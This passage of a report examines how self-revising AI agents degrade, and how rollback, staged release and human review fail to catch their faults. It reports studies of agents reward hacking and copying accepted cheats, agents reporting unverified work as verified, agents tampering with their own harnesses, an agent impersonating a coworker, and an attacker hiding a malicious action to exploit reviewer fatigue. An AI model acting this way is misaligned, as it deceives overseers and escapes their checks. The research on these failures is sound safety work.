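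The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. For example, the first task might lead the agent to write a tool that unpacks archives, and the second might give it an archive designed to overwrite system files. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 76 percent, which is roughly the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks the new situation needed. Scanning each tool when the agent writes it would miss these cases. The 65.5 percent figure doesn't show how much harm reuse adds, because agents often write insecure code at the first attempt.

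These models are all old by now, and few shop owners ask for malicious code, but the falling refusal rates still matter to them. Refusing did not raise the agents' scores on the bug reports or programming problems, so the agents could lose that behaviour while their scores improved. The same could happen to any habit that the score leaves out, such as checking the quantity in an order.

### Later work on memory and skills

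In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, and all seven became less safe. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful browser tasks without memories and 51 percent with them. To test whether the longer prompt caused the increase, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38 percent. Memories of completed tasks describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

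Newer models show the problem too, though its size is harder to establish. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that could not. The assistants ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The self-revising agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed copies failed none, but the researchers had searched for task sequences that produced this contrast. Across every version tried during the search, the self-revising agents failed 32 percent of tests and the fixed copies 24 percent. Even that gap may be somewhat inflated, because the search kept adjusting tasks in the same direction. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, when it should have hidden them by default.

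A harmful instruction can also outlast the task that contained it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a script that sends a project's local settings to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as a skill. Much later, somebody asks for the project's standard scripts, and the agent includes the one that sends the settings out. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all with the same underlying model. After malicious tasks, every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session of harmless requests. Checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it reused them cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. This incremental fix worked well, though the agents lost some useful steps along with the unsafe ones.

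*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found that when models from three families updated their weights through self-training, their refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps.

### Why a higher score does not credit the change

An agent that revises itself usually keeps the revisions that raise its score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a passing test shows only that one piece of code works under the conditions checked. But the lesson the agent draws from that success may influence hundreds of later decisions. The score can also rise because the agent had more attempts, used more computing power or had seen the same tasks before.

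They therefore recommend comparing the revised agent with a frozen copy that gets the same tools and budget but cannot keep the change. If Aₜ is the old agent, Aₜ₊₁ the revised one, and s the score on a task q with budget B, the gain from the change is

ΔJ = average over new tasks of [s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B)]

The frozen and revised agents must be compared on new tasks, since an agent can fit itself to the ones it used to write or select its revisions. Results should also be compared task by task, because a higher average can include new failures. If the frozen agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and the revised agent completes 84, the revised agent may have gained ten tasks and lost six, and the six may include the checkout.

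Improvements can look smaller in fair comparisons. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which self-revising harnesses did not consistently beat a simple search for better answers with the same budget, and their gains carried over poorly to new tasks. In 15 of 60 runs in another study, a harness looking for faults to fix added a permanent rule against a failure that had never happened.

Testing each revision before accepting it gives limited protection. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of accepted changes that did harm from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 percent. Judgments made when selecting changes matched results on unseen tasks only about 56 percent of the time. The safeguards seem to have made the system more cautious but no better at telling good changes from bad ones.

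### A fixed core and a gate

Developers can limit the damage by deciding in advance what the agent may never change. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a system of nine agents that trades shares and revises its own instructions. Steward ran for 102 trading days on live prices with simulated money. Its design addresses problems that any self-revising agent has, although trading differs from software maintenance.

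One risk is that the agent grades itself. If its opinion of its own work drives the revisions, nothing corrects its optimism, as with coding agents that wrongly report success. Steward's evening agent graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. Code that tracked prices found that the holdings agents chose to sell later gained another $19,900, while the sales had earned $800. The grades did not reveal this pattern, although a sale can be sensible even if the price later rises. Steward therefore computes its measures of success from prices and trades.

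A revision can also weaken the rules that limit risk. In the shop, the agent might conclude from a few grateful reviews that loyal customers should be exempt from the monthly cap on credits. Steward prevents such changes with a fixed core containing the order calculations, the trading limits and the instructions of two supervising agents. The limits are program code that no prompt can alter. The form for proposing a revision lists only the six agents whose instructions may change, so a proposal cannot name the supervisors.

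Everything else passes through a gate, which is also ordinary code. Each quarter, an agent reviews the graded record and proposes up to three short additions or deletions, each justified by a number from the record. The gate rejects proposals that are too long, nearly repeat an existing one, or use absolute words such as "always". It logs every decision, and one command can undo all of a quarter's revisions.

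In the first quarter, the system proposed only one change, a rule to buy less after bad economic news. The gate rejected it because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Feng and colleagues then replayed recorded mornings with and without the rule, and trade sizes differed no more than they did between two runs of the old instructions. The rule had no detectable effect on trade size, but the gate had rejected it for an unrelated reason.

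The second quarter's proposal, which passed, told the evening agent to recommend action on any opportunity it had missed on three or more evenings. In replays, the agent used the required wording in 5 of 20 runs where the rule applied, and never where it didn't. Yet it brought up 25 of the 64 recurring misses, compared with 26 before the change. The rule depended on a count of earlier misses that nobody had given the agent. Such a revision passes every formal check and looks like progress in the log, but replays that cost about $16 revealed the problem.

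Neither proposal tried to loosen a limit, so these two quarters did not test whether the gate would block such a change. The core's protection follows from the design, and it covers only rules that somebody thought to put there. A coding agent is also harder to constrain than a trader, because the gate is itself software that the agent may be able to edit. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit in which self-improving agents had tampered with their harnesses, and some of the changes remained in the lineage of the best-scoring version. The shop's owner would have to keep the credit cap and the hidden tests somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access.

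### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reading other agents' work can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody revises its weights, notes or rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution could not pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they could not complete.

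Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 lone agents that were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty shared file and were not given that sentence.

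Some agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had caught them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The acceptance label seems to work partly as permission, while the code itself shows agents a method that passes. A rejected shortcut left in the history of the shop's repository could have a similar effect, though Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work helps.

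Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

The effect was much weaker when a new agent took over with only written notes. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32 percent of the others. With a new agent and only notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new conversation for each request may therefore limit the effect, although it made agents forget earlier requirements in Cuadron and Gupta's chains.

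Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, so the spread is not inevitable. The experiments made cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass, and most of the experiments planted the first cheat. They show how strongly agents can influence one another, but not how often this happens in practice.

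### When the supplier replaces the model

When an owner rents a model, the supplier may replace it with a new version. A direct test would run the same requests before and after the switch, with the notes, tools and harness held fixed. Comparisons between models give indirect evidence, and Vaid's experiments found large differences. One accepted cheat in the file raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. But the supplier's name doesn't reliably predict whether a model will cheat, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

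A safeguard that suits one model can also work less well with the next. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for the company's newer GPT-5.6 Luna. An owner who relied on such a note would have lost much of its protection by upgrading.

New versions are usually better on average, though the coding benchmarks include exceptions. Steward can also switch briefly to a second supplier's model when a call to its usual model keeps failing, so two decisions on the same day may come from different models.

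The supplier can also change the harness. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, in which the quality of the agent's work rose and fell even though the model stayed the same. Fixing the model version therefore doesn't keep the agent's behaviour constant.

Changes can interact, too. Suppose the old model with its old notes completes 80 percent of the shop's test requests. The new model with the old notes completes 88 percent, the old model with revised notes 84 percent, and the new model with revised notes 85 percent. Zhou and colleagues measure such interactions, in their case between a model and its harness, by subtracting the results of the two separate changes from those of the combined change and the starting point:

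I = 85 − 88 − 84 + 80 = −7

Switching an agent to a new model and revising its saved notes might each help on their own, but the revised notes could make the new model perform worse. This is a realistic worry because models differ in how well they follow saved guidance, and weak ones often fail to use it at all. To find the problem, the owner would have to test the new model with both the old and revised notes, and test again whenever the agent rewrites them.

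## What rollback, staged release and human review can catch

Few owners will test every combination of model and notes, so some faulty changes will reach live software. Programmers had defences against such changes long before agents existed. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, staged release gives a change to a few users before the rest, and human review holds a change until a person has looked at it.

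| Safeguard | What can reveal a fault | What it can reverse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Nothing in the rollback itself; a test, an alarm or a person must report the fault | Code, settings, saved data and the agent's memory | Payments, messages and other outside effects; faults in the request or the plan |
| Staged release | Crashes, errors and complaints among the first users | The spread of the new version to everyone else | Rare faults, faults that need unusual conditions, and wrong results that look normal |
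| Human review | The code, plan or command that a person reads | Nothing, but it can stop a change before it takes effect | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to notice |

### Why restoring an agent may not help

A programmer can restore an earlier version of the code, and an administrator can restore the database from a backup. A harness can also return the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its conversation, plan and notes. In each case, a person or program must first notice that the work has gone wrong and decide how far back to go.

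In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the 88 runs where they measured the timing, the mistake typically came 18 percent of the way through, and the typical gap before the visible failure was two thirds of the run. Restoring a checkpoint saved shortly before the failure would therefore often restore the mistake too.

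In 68 runs (72 percent), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Restoring the agent to the point just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have started with the same fault. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. If the shop's harness restores the agent to just before it edited the discount rule, the agent reads "orders of €100 or more" again and may well count shipping again. Mehta found that models usually fixed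 a given bug on all five attempts or on none, which suggests that such repeats are common. A second attempt is more useful if the agent learns something new, such as what the owner meant by an order.

Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards could have both detected the mistake and reached the faulty information. Checkpoints could have done both in one run, human review in 31, and an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence in 70. The last figure assumes a good judge, and real model reviewers did little better than guessing in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

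Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. If the harness crashes just after the agent credits a customer €8.30, and then restores the agent to a checkpoint from a minute earlier, the agent has no record of the credit and can issue it again. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which restored agents could repeat completed actions in this way, including payments.

Ordinary programs prevent double payments by attaching a unique key to each request, so the payment service ignores a second request with the same key. An agent writes its request from scratch each time. If the wording or format changes, a key computed from the request also changes, and the service treats the repeat as a new payment. The shop could instead compute the key from the order number and promotion name. This is a good incremental fix, but somebody has to design an equivalent for every kind of outside action the agent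 can take.

Some actions have lasting effects even when they involve no payment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have removed its mistaken belief but left the account with the wrong name.

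These numbers are rough. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and people have not yet checked a sample of it. In the 88 runs where a human had already labeled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin within one step of that label 59 percent of the time, though the two labels do not mean quite the same thing. Nobody reran the agents to see whether restoring them would have worked. A fresh attempt might have produced a better plan, in which case 35 is too low.

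The runs are also mostly question answering and programming in isolated environments, not software maintenance. In 92 of them, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. Rollback would probably work less well in a live shop, where agents send emails and issue credits.

Restoring code also gets harder with time. An owner who discovers the shipping error in June can go back to the code from before the March change, but that would also remove the members' rate and every other change made since. Undoing only the March change would work if no later change depended on it, but the members' rate does. The owner then needs a new correction, which can also go wrong.

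### How large a trial has to be

A staged release is meant to reveal faults while they are still recent and affect few people. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests, independently of one another, and n requests go to the new version during the trial, the chance that the fault occurs at least once is

P(fault occurs) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 has this chance of occurring in a trial of 5,000 requests:

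1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39

Suppose a change makes 1 request in 10,000 fail, and a staged release tries it on 5,000 requests before releasing it to everyone. About 61 percent of such trials finish without a single failure. After a trial like that, a service with a million requests a day would release the change to everyone and have about 100 failures a day. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure during the trial takes about 30,000 requests. Large companies get that many in minutes, but a shop with 200 orders a day that sends a tenth of them to the new version would need about four years.

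The fault must also be noticeable. If monitoring recognises a fraction d of the failures, the chance of detecting the fault is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With d at one fifth, the 39 percent falls to about 10 percent. If the shop's shipping error affects one order in 50, it has a 98 percent chance of occurring among the first 200 orders. But charging €91.80 instead of €102 produces no error message and gives the customer no reason to complain, so d is near zero and a longer trial hardly helps.

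Agents make rare faults harder to catch in trials because they produce more changes. Suppose the shop makes eight times as many changes and divides the same 5,000 trial requests among them. Each change then gets 625 requests, and the chance that the rare fault occurs during its trial falls from 39 to 6 percent. Testing several changes on the same requests avoids this, but then the owner has to work out which change caused a failure.

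When a trial reveals a fault, the owner can move its users back to the old version. This does not reverse what the new version did to their data, but the trial limits how many people are affected, which is especially useful for irreversible actions. The shop could have issued credits to 1 percent of the eligible customers first and checked those accounts by hand. A staged release cannot limit the damage from a command that deletes the whole database, like the one at PocketOS, because the command affects every customer at once.

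### A fault that lay dormant for months

The formula assumes that later requests resemble those in the trial. Some faults appear only under conditions absent from the trial, such as heavy traffic or the last day of a tax year. A large outage at Microsoft shows how long such a fault can stay hidden.

On 12 November 2026, many customers lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other Microsoft 365 services. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, 20 November 2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to Exchange Online. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity when traffic from Microsoft Teams moved to the same servers and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft says the service could normally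 have handled this combination.

Microsoft's preliminary report traced the defect behind its Microsoft 365 outage to a July update (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on machines with more cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then hit the same defect. At the worst point, reached within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

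In the formula, f was practically zero on ordinary days and very high on that day. Trying the July update on more users in July would not have revealed the defect, though a heavier load test on the newer machines might have.

The delay also weakened rollback. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's "normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's word for staged release, and a feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program off without a new release. Engineers had to write and distribute an update that restored the earlier behaviour.

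Microsoft's release procedure is more careful than most. In a statement about an earlier outage, quoted in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, the company says it releases changes in five stages, called rings, over several days. A change goes first to machines without customer data, then to Microsoft's staff, and finally to customers. In that outage, a hidden defect made the release system send a change to every ring at once.

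Microsoft did not attribute the November outage to AI. Changes that people manage therefore have the same weakness, and it would be unfair to count it against agents alone. Agents could still make it matter more, because a larger number of changes will probably leave more dormant faults that can interact.

A larger number of urgent changes also leaves less time for trials. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that other outages that month, at the US National Security Agency and several banks, were linked to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. A trial lasting several days may carry more risk than releasing the repair immediately.

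### Bainbridge's argument about human monitors

A person who knows what the software is for could catch faults that cause no crash or alarm, but people may not do this reliably. In *Ironies of Automation*, a well-known paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

Designers automate the parts of the work they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains, this removes the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder. The operator also needs time to switch from watching to acting. Bainbridge adds that taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, and that diagnosing a fault requires an understanding of the process. In studies of plant operators, experienced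 operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. An expert who has spent years only watching a machine may therefore perform like a beginner in an emergency.

Programmers who direct agents get less practice writing code, and they may know less about a system they did not build. The comparison with plant operators is not exact, because an operator may have only minutes to act, whereas a reviewer can usually leave a pull request until the next day. Bainbridge's argument fits best when an unattended system breaks at night and a programmer has to repair code that nobody has read.

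### How many agent changes a person reviews

The measured share of agents' changes that people review depends heavily on which projects and reviewers are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. Other AI agents often did all the reviewing for the rest, and people took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

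But agents are especially active in projects that review little. In projects where both people and agents had opened pull requests, 29 percent of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35 percent of the people's. People took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' requests in these projects and 31 percent of the people's. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2 percent of those on people's work. Developers may read code without leaving a record on GitHub, so these figures probably understate human review.

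*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time. The share of agents' changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same rate as for human work. But in 40 percent of cases, the only reviewer of an agent's change was the developer who had requested it, compared with 21.5 percent for human work.

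Agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For some errors, this person is the best available check. Only the shop's owner, for example, knows whether the €100 was supposed to include shipping. But the owner's approval adds very little for other errors, such as a security flaw in code the owner cannot read. These open-source figures count reviews and do not measure how closely people looked.

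### How reviewers change with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over seven months in 2025. Each person had done at least ten reviews. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten stages, from earliest to latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
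| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most other reviews left comments without a verdict. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think that growing backlogs explain the delay and that people spent less time reading.

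Several results suggest that improvements in the agents do not fully explain the increase in approvals. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date added almost nothing to the prediction. The size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of human work in the same projects fell. But reviewers may also learn to give agents more suitable tasks or to recognise safe changes quickly, and either would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers missed, so it provides stronger evidence of declining effort than of declining safety.

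*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same experience effect after accounting for the size of each change, but it uses the same collection of reviews, so it is not independent confirmation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis that points the other way. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. The extra rounds may reflect closer attention or code that needed more corrections.

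The results of Yu and Agarwal can both be right. Projects may have begun to review more of their agents' changes while experienced reviewers paid less attention to each one. Jarmak explains the pressure on reviewers by noting that review capacity does not grow when agents produce more patches, and that telling people to be more careful does not increase it. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend six minutes on each of 20 changes, but only 45 seconds on each of 160.

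### What approval prompts catch

The evidence on how well people vet individual commands is less encouraging than the evidence on how well they review finished code. For its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic had an outside company pay 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a command that looked clearly dangerous but did no harm if approved.

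Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even early in a session, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Even with those caveats, human approval was a much weaker safeguard than the classifier in this experiment.

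Developers' own accounts help explain why. Those in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and files, and found that failures of user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the prompt did not show what approval would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

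Anthropic's users rejected 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions and approve less automatically when there is something meaningful to read. The higher rejection rate does not mean that plan review catches more harm, because a user may reject a plan out of preference rather than because it is dangerous.

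### Whether to review fewer changes more carefully

If reviewers' attention is scarce, it may be better to focus it on the riskiest work. Even people who disagree about the future of review tend to recommend this. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already meet every stated goal of review, but would still have people examine major design decisions, critical security code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is broad and would cover the shop's discount. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defends review more strongly but also rejects having a person read every line. It recommends extra tests, a review by the code's owner and a staged release for high-risk changes, and much lighter checks for documentation changes.

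A calculation shows when targeting pays. Suppose agents submit 160 changes a day, of which eight are faulty, and a 45-second look catches 10 percent of faults. Reading everything then finds 0.8 faults a day on average. If the reviewer instead spends six minutes on each of 20 changes and catches half of the faults in them, the number found is

8 × s × 0.5 = 4s

where s is the share of all faults that the 20 chosen changes contain. Targeting is better if s is above 20 percent. A random choice would contain 12.5 percent, so the selection has to beat chance, though not by much. These catch rates are only illustrative, and the 140 changes that nobody reads may include the most harmful fault of the day.

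Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar choice with 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard gave each action a risk score and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first C actions, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further action, to a minimum of 20 percent.

| Actions before the reviewer tires (C) | Danger that gets through when the reviewer sees everything | Danger that gets through at the best selection | Share reviewed at the best selection |
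|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In a simulation with C = 25, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40 percent of the time when the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when the guard sent only about a quarter of them.

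Turan says these results follow from the assumed reviewer, not from observing people. The assumption seems too generous, since Anthropic's testers began by noticing about 17 percent of dangerous commands, not 100 percent. Showing people fewer prompts might keep them nearer to 17 percent than to 5. That would help, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that a form of targeting weakened protection. Some participants wrote rules in advance for which actions an agent could take, and others decided on each action as it came up. In an initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the task. Only 16 of them wrote rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the full sample gave a similar result. Participants who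 decided each time still approved 40 percent of the overreach they saw. The rules probably blocked less because people could not foresee what the agent would do, which is also a difficulty for owners who list an agent's permissions in advance.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products, including OpenAI's Codex, that let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask a person only when an action would cross its boundary. A person therefore reviews the actions that could affect the outside world, and no one has to predict which actions will be mistakes. But this check doesn't catch a wrong discount rule, because the agent can write one without leaving the sandbox.

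*Waypoint* (2026) tested an interface for reviewing an agent's plan, designed to help people who read selectively. It shows the agent's assumptions and directs attention to the choices with the largest consequences. Participants made 83 interventions with it and 54 with the coding tool's ordinary planning mode. But reviews averaged 18.0 minutes rather than 8.2, so people intervened less often per minute. The extra interventions focused more on the program's behaviour and how to verify it. They may have been more valuable, but the count alone doesn't measure that.

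No published experiment seems to have compared reviewing every agent change with spending the same amount of time on only the riskiest ones, measured by the faults that reached users. The case for targeted review therefore rests on arithmetic, simulation and indirect evidence about attention. It is most convincing for actions that are easy to identify as dangerous, such as deletions and payments, and weaker for regressions, because a change that looks minor can break a feature elsewhere.

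The most useful thing for the shop's owner to review may be one line of the plan. If the agent had written "the €100 includes shipping", the owner could have corrected it in a few seconds without reading any code. But the agent could have written that line only if it had identified its own assumption.

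## Whether steady improvement closes the gap

A stronger model would notice more of its own assumptions, so more of its plans would include a line about shipping. Defenders of incremental fixes expect similar progress on every kind of failure, and the recent record supports them. In one model family, the chance of a first failure in Cuadron and Gupta's chains halved within four months. In SWE-CI, newer models always outscored older ones from the same provider. Replit and Railway both changed their systems after agents deleted customers' data.

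### Paid work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index measures progress on a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

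The best agent's rate was 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 less than a year later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November. Better harnesses contributed to the increase. The Center added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

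Acceptable projects became about sixteen times as common in thirteen months, but the share of unacceptable ones fell by only two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. A client who inspects every delivery benefits from the increase in acceptable work and loses only the time it takes to reject the rest, whereas an unattended system builds on whatever the agent delivers. The projects are also self-contained, so the index does not measure what happens when one builds on another.

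Work inside an organisation seems harder to hand over to agents. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored agents on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models met about 65 percent of the scoring criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

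### Long tasks with cheap checks

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains how agents can finish very large programming tasks despite frequent mistakes. The agent writes a large set of tests, then keeps changing the program to get more of them to pass. A mistake usually causes a test to fail and wastes only time, so the repair rate r in the two-state model is high.

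Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that agents could complete about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between a month and several years, if the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. It gave agents two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents appeared to do 3 to 12 months' worth of human work, and in one project they came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features. A person spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start and sometimes had to remind the agents to continue.

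Redwood Research also expects progress on such tasks to speed up. An agent that notices and repairs every mistake could work on a task of any length, so each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last. This is the most direct argument that gradual improvement could remove the problem of long tasks.

This seems to conflict with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its work is right. The results probably differ because of where the right answers come from. Redwood Research found agents especially good at building replacements for existing programs, and an old program can supply the correct output for any input. The shop's discount rule has no earlier version to copy. Even on easily checked tasks, Redwood Research estimated that the task length at which agents succeed 90 percent of the time was far shorter, and expected it to be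 closer to hours or days than months at the end of 2026.

### Dependable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers have often built dependable systems from parts that fail. Computer networks lose pieces of data constantly, but the receiving computer notices the gap and asks for the missing piece again. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a machine can also get reliable results from faulty components by running several copies and taking a majority vote. If three components each fail with probability e, independently of one another, the vote fails with probability

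3e² − 2e³

At e = 0.05, that is 0.7 percent instead of 5 percent.

These methods work less well for agents, because an agent often cannot tell that a requirement is missing, whereas a computer can easily detect missing data. Voting also cannot correct misreadings that all the agents share, as in Cai and colleagues' comparison of candidate programs. If shared misreadings make up half of the 5 percent, the vote fails about 2.7 percent of the time, which is still a real improvement but far from 0.7 percent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying their separate failure rates.

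### Slow adoption and recovery from harm

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find failures while the stakes are low. They also favour building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to prevent every failure.

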